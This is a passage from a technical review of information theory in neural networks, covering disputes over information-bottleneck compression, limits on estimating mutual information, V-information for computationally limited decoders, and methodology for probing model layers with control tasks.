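−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

where tᵢ is the layer's activation vector for input i. The formula depends only on distances between these vectors. If they all coincide, it gives 0. If they are all far apart compared with σ, it gives log₂ N, and if they form K tight, distant clusters of equal size, it gives log₂ K. The choice of σ therefore has the same role as the bin width.

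Such estimates can violate the laws of mutual information. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 2 neurons came before a layer of 12. Throughout training, the binned estimate of information about the input was higher in the later layer, which the data processing inequality rules out for exact values. The estimate was higher because the wider layer had more combinations of bins. Estimates of I(T;Y) can also be far off. In one study, a network classified MNIST handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy, but the estimate for its last layer was about 1 bit. Fano's inequality implies that a classifier with this accuracy on ten equally common classes must have at least 3.0 bits of information about the label.

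### Noise inside the network

For I(X;T) to change during training, the network has to lose information. Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that do. They added independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden neuron:

T = f(previous layer) + Z

Here the noise is part of the system, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy emphasize, and the network trains with the noisy values, so I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. In kernel density estimation, the noise exists only in the analysis.

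A little noise barely affects such a network's accuracy. On MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues counted an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1 and 86 with σ = 0.2, but about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. At low noise levels, the representations were also similar to those of the network without noise.

They explained compression with a single noisy tanh neuron and the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 has a different label. At first the weight is zero, so all four outputs are the same and I(X;T) is 0. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and the information would reach 2 bits if the noise never confused any two of them. Then tanh pushes the outputs for the three inputs with the same label towards −1, one after another, and the noise makes them indistinguishable. The information is 1.5 bits when two have merged and 0.81 bits when all three have. The measured information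 dipped twice, at around 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, when these mergers took place.

The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network. With σ = 0.005, I(X;T) in the fifth layer rose until epoch 28 as the activation vectors spread out, and fell from about epoch 80 as they formed clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label. Compression can therefore be real in a noisy network, but it depends on the noise level. With σ = 0.01 the vectors still formed clusters, yet I(X;T) hardly fell, because the noise made nearby vectors hard to tell apart even before the clusters became tight.

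Clusters can also form without saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a purely linear network and in a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, contrary to the view that only saturating neurons compress. But a version of the 2017 network that used ordinary ReLU showed almost no compression.

They also trained the tanh network with a constraint that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of unit length. Few neurons saturated, and compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. That network's test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while its fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. Compression was clearly unnecessary on this small task, though it may help on others.

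The main drawback of noisy networks is that the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information accurately grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For one plot in their paper, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within 10% of the plot's vertical range. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

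For an ordinary MNIST network, they went back to binning, with only two bins per neuron. The entropy stayed near the maximum possible for 10,000 images in all layers and epochs, so almost every image had its own combination of bins. But after one epoch, the activation vectors in the last two layers were already closer together for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. Wide layers can thus form clusters without visible movement on the information plane.

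### Where the compression dispute stands

Most of the evidence now contradicts the general claims of 2017, although compression does occur in some networks. Of the twenty studies in Geiger's table, six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Geiger argues that many of these results do not really conflict, because the studies used different estimators and so measured different things under the same name.

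A few studies avoided this problem because their layers had a finite number of possible values:

- Nguyen and Choi trained networks with random binary neurons on the 2017 task and could calculate both quantities exactly. Both rose throughout training. There was no compression phase even when the training objective explicitly rewarded a low I(X;T).
- Raj and colleagues trained networks whose weights and activations were all +1 or −1. I(X;T) fell, but at the same time as I(T;Y) rose.
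- Balda and colleagues treated the network's predicted class as T. Its entropy increased during training, and they proved a lower bound on it that also increases.

None of the three found a fitting phase followed by a separate compression phase. But these networks are unusual, and the results don't show what happens in networks with real-valued activations and noise.

Studies disagree less about fitting. Most found that I(T;Y) rises, as it must if a noisy or discrete network learns to classify well. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Some networks are invertible by design, so they keep all information about the input until the final classification, yet they still perform well. Geiger allows that compression and generalization may be correlated in the output layer, as two groups found. As a network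 becomes more confident, it produces fewer distinct patterns of output probabilities, which lowers the binned entropy.

Geiger still considers the information plane a useful summary of geometry, since it shows with two numbers per layer how the activations spread and separate during training. This seems reasonable, as long as the paper labels the axis with a term such as "binned entropy" and states the bin width.

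The introduction to *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) still describes results as heavily dependent on the estimator. It cites work by Wickstrøm and colleagues that found both phases in VGG16, a large image classifier. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a limited decoder can reconstruct a layer's input instead of estimating mutual information. Conklin and colleagues studied language models with an estimator that compares activation vectors with random directions, which works like a soft form of binning. The two phases they reported may therefore also reflect geometry, and they don't show that the model has lost the information in the strict sense.

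### When the input determines the label

The 2017 task had random labels, but in most classification datasets each image has one correct class. Kolchinsky and Tracey showed that in that case the layers of an accurate classifier cannot trade prediction for compression. They also showed that if the relationship between input and label is within a small distance ε of a deterministic one, layers can differ in I(T;Y) by at most an amount of order −ε log ε, which shrinks to zero with ε. The pattern Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, in which later layers give up some information about the label to compress further, should therefore be rare in accurate classifiers.

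Kolchinsky and Tracey tested their analysis on MNIST with a noisy bottleneck layer of two neurons. They varied the weight on compression and found only three kinds of solution, with no compression, one cluster for each digit, or a single cluster for everything. To reach the points in between, they changed the objective to

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)²

On the sloping part of the information curve, both quantities have the same value r, so the objective is r − βr². It is largest at r = 1/(2β), so each β gives a different point. At β = 0.25, for example, the best representation keeps 2 bits.

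The new objective reached these points, but the representations were not especially meaningful. In one run, eight of the ten digits shared a cluster, while 1 and 7 each had their own. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. Since the digits are about equally common, any split into groups of eight, one and one has nearly the same mutual information. A layer's coordinates on the plane therefore do not show *which* distinctions it keeps.

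### How much information a sample can certify

Could a better estimator solve the problem of measurement, at least for noisy networks? McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no estimator can guarantee a large value without assumptions about the data. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96, the number it returns will be no more than

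2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples, one can certify at most 32.6 nats of mutual information, or 47 bits (a nat is 1.44 bits). Certifying 100 bits would require about 90 trillion samples.

Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the proof only needs to consider lower bounds on entropy. It compares two distributions that are hard to tell apart from a sample of size N. The first has very high entropy because it is spread over a huge number of rare outcomes. The second replaces the rare outcomes with a much smaller set of equally likely ones, whose number is still proportional to N². A sample from either distribution will probably contain none of these outcomes twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. The second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A valid method must return a low number for it, and therefore also for the first.

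The limit is even lower, ln N, in a related setting where the joint distribution is known exactly and only the separate distributions of the two variables have to be sampled. MINE, a popular estimator, trains a neural network to maximize a lower bound on mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially.

The theorem limits what an estimator can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be close to the truth. McAllester and Stratos themselves proposed such an estimator, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another. The theorem matters much less for the vertical axis of the information plane, which measures information about the label. A label with a thousand classes has at most 10 bits of entropy, and a few thousand samples are in principle enough to certify that much. The limit is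 a problem for the horizontal axis, which measures information about the input, because a layer may well keep hundreds of bits about a photograph.

### What invertible re-encoding hides

Even with a perfect estimator and just enough noise in the network, mutual information would not show whether anyone could use what a layer contains. Let g be an invertible function and T′ = g(T). T and T′ can each be computed from the other, so by the data processing inequality they carry equal information about Y and about X.

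Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information partly because networks that encode the same information in different neurons then have the same position on the information plane. They also acknowledged that when a rule determines the label, randomly shuffling the inputs can make a simple rule extremely complicated without changing the mutual information. To address this problem, they made the labels slightly random, with probabilities that depend on the input's distance from the boundary between the classes.

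A small example shows how little noise may help. A layer consists of 12 binary digits, all 4,096 combinations are equally likely, and the first digit is the label. A second layer contains the same vectors after a fixed random shuffle, so that each combination stands for a different one. Both layers have 12 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. Binning gives the same values for both. So does adding Gaussian noise, as far as I(X;T) is concerned, because the shuffled vectors occupy the same 4,096 points with the same probabilities. With σ = 0.05, both layers also keep practically the whole bit about the label, since an error requires noise of ten standard deviations. (Stronger noise would favour the first layer, where only errors in one digit matter.)

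Yet reading the label from the first layer takes one digit, while reading it from the second takes a table of 4,096 entries. For a layer of 128 digits, the table would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries. If a good cipher does the shuffling, there is no known practical way to read the label without the key. The information plane would still put this layer at the same point as one where the label is easy to read.

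Amjad and Geiger listed four properties that a representation should have for classification: it should be informative about the label, be compressed, allow a simple decision rule, and change little when the input changes slightly. As a training objective, the information bottleneck measures only the first two, because an invertible function can destroy the other two without changing the objective's value. In a deterministic network, the objective is also either infinite or constant over whole regions of the weights, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

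Networks trained with bottleneck methods nevertheless perform well. Amjad and Geiger attribute this to practical changes to the objective, such as adding noise, including the decision rule, or replacing mutual information with a bound. Alemi and colleagues, for instance, replace I(T;Y) with the log loss of a trained decoder network. Scrambling the layer in a way that this decoder cannot undo raises the loss, even though I(T;Y) stays the same.

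## What is information for a decoder with limited computing power?

Reversibly scrambling a layer does not change its mutual information with the target, because mutual information assumes a decoder that can undo the scrambling. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines an alternative called V-information. Like mutual information, it measures the reduction in the best achievable log loss, but it takes the best loss over a chosen set of decoders instead of over all possible ones.

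### The decoder family and its two entropies

A decoder f takes either a layer representation t or a blank input (∅) and returns a probability forecast for the feature Y. The forecast given t is f[t], which assigns probability f[t](y) to the value y. A *decoder family* V is a set of such decoders that satisfies *optional ignorance*, which ensures that the representation can always be ignored: if some decoder in V returns a forecast P for some input, then V also contains a decoder that returns P for every input, including ∅.

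Every family has two entropies:

Hᵥ(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

Hᵥ(Y|T) = inf E[−log₂ f[T](Y)]

Here "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that the decoders in V can reach or approach. The first is the *V-entropy*, the loss of the best forecast without T, and the second is the *conditional V-entropy*, the loss of the best forecast with T. *V-information* is the difference:

Iᵥ(T → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y|T)

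Most probes meet the condition. A logistic decoder ignores its input when all its weights are zero, and its constant term can then produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, note that most neural networks also meet the condition, as long as none of their parameters are frozen during fine-tuning. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives an equivalent definition without the blank input, in which the V-entropy is the loss of the best constant forecast in the family.

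Without optional ignorance, the measure can give absurd results. Suppose Y and T are independent fair coins and the family contains a single decoder. The decoder gives the probability that Y is heads as ½ when its input is blank, 0.9 when T is heads and 0.1 when T is tails. Its expected loss is 1 bit without T and 1.74 bits with T, so the measured information is −0.74 bits. If the decoder instead forecasts 0.9 for a blank input and ½ whenever it sees T, then T appears to supply 0.74 bits about Y, even though the coins are independent. Xu and colleagues show that such failures can occur with any family of decoders for discrete variables that lacks optional ignorance.

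### Two bits and their XOR

We can now work out exactly the earlier example of a layer with two independent fair bits, a and b. The feature Y is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, and the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic decoder computes a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c and forecasts Y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its loss in nats is s(z) = ln(1 + e^z) when Y is 0, and s(−z) when Y is 1. The four inputs are equally likely:

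| a, b | Y | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c | s(c) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | s(−w₂ − c) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | s(−w₁ − c) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | s(w₁ + w₂ + c) |

The four arguments of s in the last column add up to zero for any weights. Since s is convex, the average loss is at least s(0) = ln 2, which is 1 bit. A constant forecast of ½ has this same loss, so the V-information is exactly 0.

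If the next layer adds the product ab as a third coordinate with weight w₃, only the last row's score changes, by w₃. The four arguments then add up to w₃ instead of zero, so the loss can approach zero when w₃ is large and negative. With w₁ = w₂ = w, w₃ = −2w and c = −w/2, the score is w/2 whenever Y is 1 and −w/2 whenever Y is 0. The loss is 0.45 bits at w = 2, about 0.01 bits at w = 10 and less than 0.0001 bits at w = 20. The V-information approaches 1 bit, although no finite weights reach it.

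Other families give other values for the same two layers:

| Decoder family | V-information from (a, b) | V-information from (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecasts | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Any function of the first coordinate | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Logistic decoders | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Any function of all coordinates | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, the decoder has unlimited computing power but sees only the bit a. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a paper on communication systems, analyses this kind of restriction. If the decoder can access only some statistic U of the representation, its loss exceeds the unrestricted optimum by exactly I(Y;T|U), the information T has about Y beyond what U provides. Here U is a, and the excess is 1 bit.

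The paper also distinguishes systems by what limits them, which extends the two-part split of a probe's loss by Pimentel and colleagues to three parts:

loss of a trained probe = H(Y|T) + [Hᵥ(Y|T) − H(Y|T)] + [loss − Hᵥ(Y|T)]

The first part is uncertainty that only a more informative representation can reduce. A richer decoder family can reduce the second part, and better training can reduce the third. A logistic probe on (a, b) has a loss of 1 bit, all of it in the second part. On (a, b, ab), a probe that stopped training at w = 2 has a loss of 0.45 bits, all of it in the third part.

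V-information therefore describes the best decoder in the family, and a particular decoder may do much worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information for the same family, where one classifies every case correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

### How computation creates usable information

The logistic family for two coordinates is strictly a different set of functions from the family for three. To make the comparison exact, we can write the first layer as (a, b, 0), which adds nothing. The function t that replaces the 0 with ab is then ordinary processing of T, and for logistic decoders

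Iᵥ(t(T) → Y) = 1 > 0 = Iᵥ(T → Y)

By the data processing inequality, processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another variable. Processing can increase V-information, so Xu and colleagues say that V-information violates the inequality. Zhang and colleagues say that it does not, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. This disagreement is about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information and the corresponding statement about V-information is false in general.

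The statement does hold when, for every decoder f in V, the decoder that first applies t and then f is also in V. Anything a decoder in V can do with t(T), another decoder in V can then do with T, so applying t cannot raise the V-information. Logistic decoders have this property for linear functions, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. A purely linear layer therefore cannot make a feature more readable to logistic decoders, but the product ab can because it is nonlinear.

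Processing can also lower V-information without destroying any information about Y. If a layer holds a and Y, a logistic decoder can recover the full bit about Y. An invertible function can turn (a, Y) into (a, b), where b is the XOR of a and Y, and the V-information then falls to 0. V-information can therefore detect a kind of re-encoding that leaves mutual information unchanged.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with encryption. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover a message encrypted with RSA by working out the private key from the public one. The encrypted and original texts therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But if V is a class of language-processing functions, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information about the label, and decryption increases it.

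They also ran an experiment on short videos of moving digits. In one dataset the motion was deterministic, so by their account every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and no method based on mutual information could put the frames in order. For decoders, they used a family of neural networks that predict images pixel by pixel. V-information fell as the distance between two frames grew, though irregularly, and for distances below nine it was enough to recover the frames' order.

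### Which of Shannon's properties survive

If V contains all possible decoders, V-information equals mutual information, because V then includes the decoder whose forecasts are always the true probabilities.

For any other decoder family, V-information is still never negative, because a decoder can ignore T. It is zero if T and Y are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent. For example, the layer (a, b) determines Y, yet its V-information for logistic decoders is zero. If a family contains only constant forecasts, V-information is zero for every layer, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* notes.

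This has consequences for attempts to remove information from a representation. Some methods train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from an opposing decoder. Xu and colleagues point out that these methods minimize V-information for that decoder's family only. They trained representations against each of three families and then attacked them with all three, using datasets on income, credit and health. The hiding generally worked best against the family used in training. In one case the representation hid the attribute from a decoder that averages over nearby examples. A two-layer network still recovered it with an AUC of 0.857. (AUC is the probability that the decoder ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

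Unlike mutual information, V-information is not symmetric. As we saw, logistic decoders get 0 bits about Y from (a, b). In the other direction, a linear decoder with a softmax output can use Y to give probability close to ½ to each of the two pairs that match it. The loss falls from 2 bits to nearly 1, so the V-information is 1 bit.

This asymmetry also breaks the additive rule in Shannon's theory that the entropy of a pair of variables equals the entropy of the first plus the conditional entropy of the second given the first, in either order. For these decoders, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 bits starting with Y, but 2 + 1 = 3 bits starting with (a, b). Xu and colleagues list the lack of such rules among the limitations of their measure.

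*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* illustrates the asymmetry of V-information with a *one-way function* h, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. According to the paper, if V contains everything computable in polynomial time, the V-information from X to h(X) is much larger than from h(X) to X. The size of the difference depends on the function, though. A one-way function on n bits may output half of its input unchanged and scramble only the rest, so an efficient decoder can get at least n/2 bits about the input from the output.

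### The link to linear regression

For real-valued features, a simple choice of V gives a familiar statistic. Let each decoder forecast a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of T plus a constant, with a fixed variance of ½. The log loss of such a forecast in nats is

(y − μ)² + ½ ln π

so minimizing it is the same as minimizing squared error. The best constant forecast has a loss of Var(Y) plus the constant. The best linear forecast has a loss of the residual variance plus the same constant, which cancels in the difference:

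Iᵥ(T → Y) = Var(Y) − residual variance = Var(Y) × R²

R² is the share of a feature's variance that linear regression explains, so a researcher who reports the R² of a linear probe is already reporting V-information divided by that variance.

The product has the drawback that it depends on the unit of measurement, because the variance of the forecasts is fixed. If the lion's distance has a standard deviation of 10 metres and R² is 0.6, the V-information is 60 nats. In kilometres it is 0.00006 nats. If the decoders may also choose their variance, the V-information is ½ log₂[1/(1 − R²)], or 0.66 bits in either unit.

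### Why a larger family may show less information

Adding decoders to a family V can lower the entropies Hᵥ(Y) and Hᵥ(Y|T) but never raise them, because each is an infimum over the family. V-information is the difference Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y|T), so it falls if Hᵥ(Y) drops more than Hᵥ(Y|T).

Suppose that 80% of photographs show a lion and that the layer is a single digit equal to the label, 1 for a lion and 0 otherwise. The family has three decoders that ignore the digit and always forecast the same probability of a lion, 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99. A fourth decoder forecasts 0.99 when the digit is 1 and 0.01 when it is 0. Without the digit, the best forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. With the digit, the loss is 0.014 bits, so the V-information is 0.986 bits. If the family also includes a constant forecast of 0.8, the loss without the digit falls to 0.722 bits and the loss with it stays the same, so the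 V-information falls to 0.707 bits.

The smaller family's 0.986 bits also exceed the mutual information, which is 0.722 bits. Zhang and colleagues say that a limited family can use less than the full mutual information, but this is guaranteed only if the family can match the label's overall frequencies. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain comes from a poor baseline.

Classification probes rarely have this problem. A softmax output with free bias terms can match any label frequencies, so Hᵥ(Y) = H(Y) for every such family. V-information then cannot fall as the family grows, and it cannot exceed mutual information. To guarantee that V-information doesn't fall, the families only need to have the same Hᵥ(Y), even if it is higher than H(Y). Gaussian decoders with a fixed variance meet this condition.

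*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures, against a shared baseline, how much of the variance in one layer can be explained from another. It covers 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and uses three nested families of maps: approximate rotations, approximate rotations with scaling, and all linear maps with a constant term. For every pair, the larger family explained more. Two layers can therefore appear different when the decoder is rigid and nearly identical when it is more flexible, so a result has no clear meaning unless the researcher names the family.

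### Estimating V-information from a sample

In practice, a researcher has N examples instead of the true distribution. The *empirical V-information* replaces both expected losses with averages over the sample and picks the best decoder for each. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on its error. If every log probability that a decoder in V can assign is between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

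|Iᵥ − empirical Iᵥ| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

in nats. R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family, which measures how well its log probabilities can match random plus and minus signs attached to the examples. A family that can match almost any pattern of signs can also fit accidents of the sample. For many families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The bound works in both directions, which is impossible for mutual information without further assumptions. Suppose a layer has so many possible values that none occurs twice in the sample. Each value might determine its label by a fixed, patternless rule, or each label might be an independent coin toss. The samples would look the same, but the mutual information is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. No estimator can therefore rule out that a layer contains a hidden feature. An estimator can rule out that a *linear* decoder could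 read much of that feature, because linear decoders are too limited to exploit a patternless rule.

For ordinary sample sizes, however, the guarantee is weak. Take a binary label, N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and B = 5, which means that no decoder may give the label a probability below 0.7%. The second term is then

2 × 5 × √(2 × 4.61 / 10,000) ≈ 0.30 nats

The V-information of a binary label with a well-fitted baseline cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so this term alone equals more than 40% of that range. Reducing this term to 0.01 nats would take about 9.2 million examples. The complexity term would add roughly another 0.2 nats for a linear decoder with scores between −5 and 5, for which a standard estimate of R is of order 5/√N.

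Xu and colleagues also worked out the bound for linear Gaussian decoders with small weights. If the representation and the feature both have a length of at most 1, their formula gives an error of 0.38 nats for the same N and δ. The V-information in this setting is at most 0.5 nats. (The printed formula appears to drop a factor of four from the complexity term, and restoring it gives 0.47.)

Typical errors are probably much smaller than the guarantee allows. In one of the paper's simulations, V-information with a Gaussian family identified which variables depended directly on which others from only about 100 examples. With B = 5, the guarantee's second term would be 3 nats at that sample size.

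Most researchers instead train a probe on one set of examples and measure its loss on another, as Zhang and colleagues do. The sample-based definition tends to overestimate the information because the decoder can overfit the sample. The held-out estimate tends to be too low because the trained probe may not be the best in the family, and it can even be negative when the true value is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore disregard anything below 0.01 bits.

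A held-out test also gives a tighter guarantee in one direction. For a fixed probe with log probabilities between −5 and 0 and 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in the average loss to 0.08 nats at the same confidence. If the label frequencies are known, this gives a usable lower bound on the V-information, but no upper bound, since V may contain a better decoder. That possibility is a serious concern for neural networks but a minor one for logistic probes, because their training has no poor local optima.

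### Forerunners in cryptography

Cryptographers had studied observers with limited computing power for decades. Yao (1982) set out to develop a theory of information "that can be accessed through a feasible computation". Vadhan (2019) writes in *Computational Entropy* that Yao introduced his version of entropy to study efficient data compression and error correction.

*A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) defines entropy relative to efficient tests. Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient test accepts samples from one noticeably more often than samples from the other. A distribution has computational entropy of at least k bits if it is indistinguishable from some distribution whose Shannon entropy is at least k. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random seed of 128 bits into a million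 bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because applying a function cannot increase Shannon entropy, but its computational entropy is a million bits, because no efficient test can tell it from a million coin tosses. Processing can therefore raise computational entropy, much as it can raise V-information.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose f is a one-way function that gives every input a different output. Given f(x), no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of guessing x. But a test that receives both f(x) and a candidate for x can compute f on the candidate and compare, so it would notice if someone replaced x with a random string. As Vadhan explains, x therefore has substantial entropy when measured by guessing and almost none when measured by imitation, although the corresponding quantities are equal for an unlimited observer. In *Computational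 analogues of entropy*, Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson compared three definitions of a related quantity and found that some are equivalent in certain models of computation and differ in others. Entropy for a limited observer has no single definition, and V-information is one choice among several.

The concept closest to V-entropy in Vadhan's survey is *KL-hardness*, a lower bound on the KL divergence between the true distribution of X given Y and anything that an efficient algorithm can generate from Y. For V-entropy, the corresponding gap is Hᵥ(X|Y) − H(X|Y), the smallest divergence that a decoder in V can achieve, although decoders output probabilities and the cryptographic algorithms generate samples. For every one-way function on n bits, the KL-hardness of the input given the output grows faster than log n. This bound is much smaller than n, which is consistent with the example of a function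 that reveals half of its input.

Most of these results assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. The XOR example does not depend on this assumption, because logistic decoders are so limited that we can calculate their best loss directly.

Statisticians approached limited information differently. Xu and colleagues recount that DeGroot, and later Grünwald and Dawid, defined an entropy for every loss function. V-information instead keeps log loss and restricts the predictor.

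### Form and running time

Vadhan limits an adversary's running time and program size, which together amount to a limit on the number of gates in a circuit. V usually restricts the form of the function instead. The two restrictions can rank tasks differently by difficulty. Computing a XOR b takes a single logic gate, but no logistic decoder can do it from (a, b). Yet the family allows a logistic decoder to perform a million multiplications on a layer of a million activations. A V-information of zero for linear decoders is therefore little evidence of how much computation the feature needs, although the title of the paper by Xu and colleagues refers to computational constraints.

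The definition allows V to limit computation directly. V could be the set of all circuits with at most s gates whose outputs select a forecast from a fixed list. Constant forecasts need no gates, so V satisfies optional ignorance. With a small s, the layer (a, b) would have 1 bit of V-information, as it should if the question is about computation. But finding the best circuit is hard because there is no known efficient way to search all circuits of a given size. Researchers choose logistic decoders and neural networks largely because gradient descent can train them.

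Xu and colleagues suggest polynomial-time functions as a family that might have a neater theory. But polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the input, and a trained layer has a fixed size. If a layer consists of 12 binary digits, any function of it is a table with 4,096 entries, so this family would include every function and V-information would equal mutual information.

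The definition also ignores how hard it is to find the decoder. In the encryption example, suppose that all the messages use the same key and that V contains every program that runs within a generous time limit. One of these programs has the private key built in, so it can quickly decrypt each message and then identify the topic. The encrypted text therefore has as much V-information as the plain text, except that decryption uses a little of the time limit. The example works for Xu and colleagues because their language-processing functions do not include decryption. Cryptographic definitions avoid the problem by choosing the key at random after fixing the adversary. The equivalent for V-information would be to supply each message with its own random public key and require one decoder to work for all the keys.

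The same issue affects probes. V-information is defined with an infimum over decoders, which amounts to assuming that the reader already has the best one. Its value is therefore the same whether that decoder takes a hundred labelled examples to learn or a million. Description length and epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, take into account how hard the decoder is to learn.

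## Which decoder should be allowed to read a layer?

V-information can be computed only after choosing a decoder family V, and its definition doesn't determine which family to choose. Researchers have long disagreed over whether probes should be simple or powerful. They disagree partly about what a layer contains and partly about errors in training probes.

### Measuring a network layer by layer

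A typical measurement has six steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that training a probe cannot change it.
2. Run labelled inputs through the network, store every layer's activations, and divide the examples into training, validation and test sets.
3. For each layer, train a decoder from V on the training set. Use the validation set to choose settings such as the strength of regularization.
4. Fit the best forecast that ignores the layer. For most classification probes, this is the frequency of each label in the training set.
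5. Subtract the decoder's average log loss on the test set from the loss of the no-input forecast. The difference is the estimated V-information.
6. Repeat this with several random seeds and data splits, and report how much the results vary.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied how LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model, adds numbers. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 123+384 = ", and a linear probe read the last token's vector at each layer. In one test, the answer was always between 500 and 509, with 400 examples of each sum. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16, and settled near 100% from layer 19.

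V-information depends on how much probability a probe gives the right answer, not only on its accuracy. Ten equally common sums have an entropy of 3.32 bits. A probe that always gives the right sum a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the V-information estimate is 3.17 bits. A probe that always gives it 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine sums also gets every answer right, but its loss is 1 bit, so the estimate is 2.32 bits.

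It is also unclear whether accuracy is higher at layer 19 because information about the sum has reached the last token, because the network has made that information easier to decode, or for both reasons. The last token is the same in every prompt, so its vector contains nothing about the sum until attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The data processing inequality allows this gain because it applies to the vectors of all the tokens together, not to each vector separately.

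Underfitting and overfitting both tend to make such held-out estimates too low. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Yet for Turkish parts of speech, their BERT probe had a loss of 0.36 bits, while their probe on fastText, which here gave each word the same vector in every context, had a loss of 0.23 bits. If BERT's vectors are all distinct, each one determines its word, so the best possible decoder for BERT would have a loss of 0.23 bits or less. The BERT probe was therefore at least 0.13 bits worse, apart from sampling error.

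The number of examples also matters. LLaMA-3-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and Yan's ten sums had 4,000 examples in total. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels, even random ones, so a low training loss is not evidence that the layer encodes them. If layers differ in width, the wider ones also give the probe more parameters to overfit with, which can be mistaken for a difference in what the layers contain.

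The maximum V-information depends on class balance. If 1% of photographs show a lion, the entropy of the label is 0.081 bits, so even a perfect layer cannot score higher. In a balanced sample, the maximum is 1 bit. Training a probe on balanced data and testing it on natural data without correcting its forecasts is a mistake. A probe that learned nothing would then forecast ½ and lose 1 bit per photograph, for an estimated V-information of −0.92 bits.

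### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task from its training labels instead of finding the answer in the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They studied ELMo, a language model with a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that take context into account. Their *control task* keeps the same inputs but randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it keeps in every sentence. Knowing grammar does not help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

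*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

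The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe's own expressive power might explain the small gain, and recommended using selectivity to design probes. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

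They did not reject larger probes altogether. A probe with a hidden layer identified the word that each word grammatically depends on with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for their simplest probe. They concluded that ELMo contains some syntactic information that the simplest probe cannot read.

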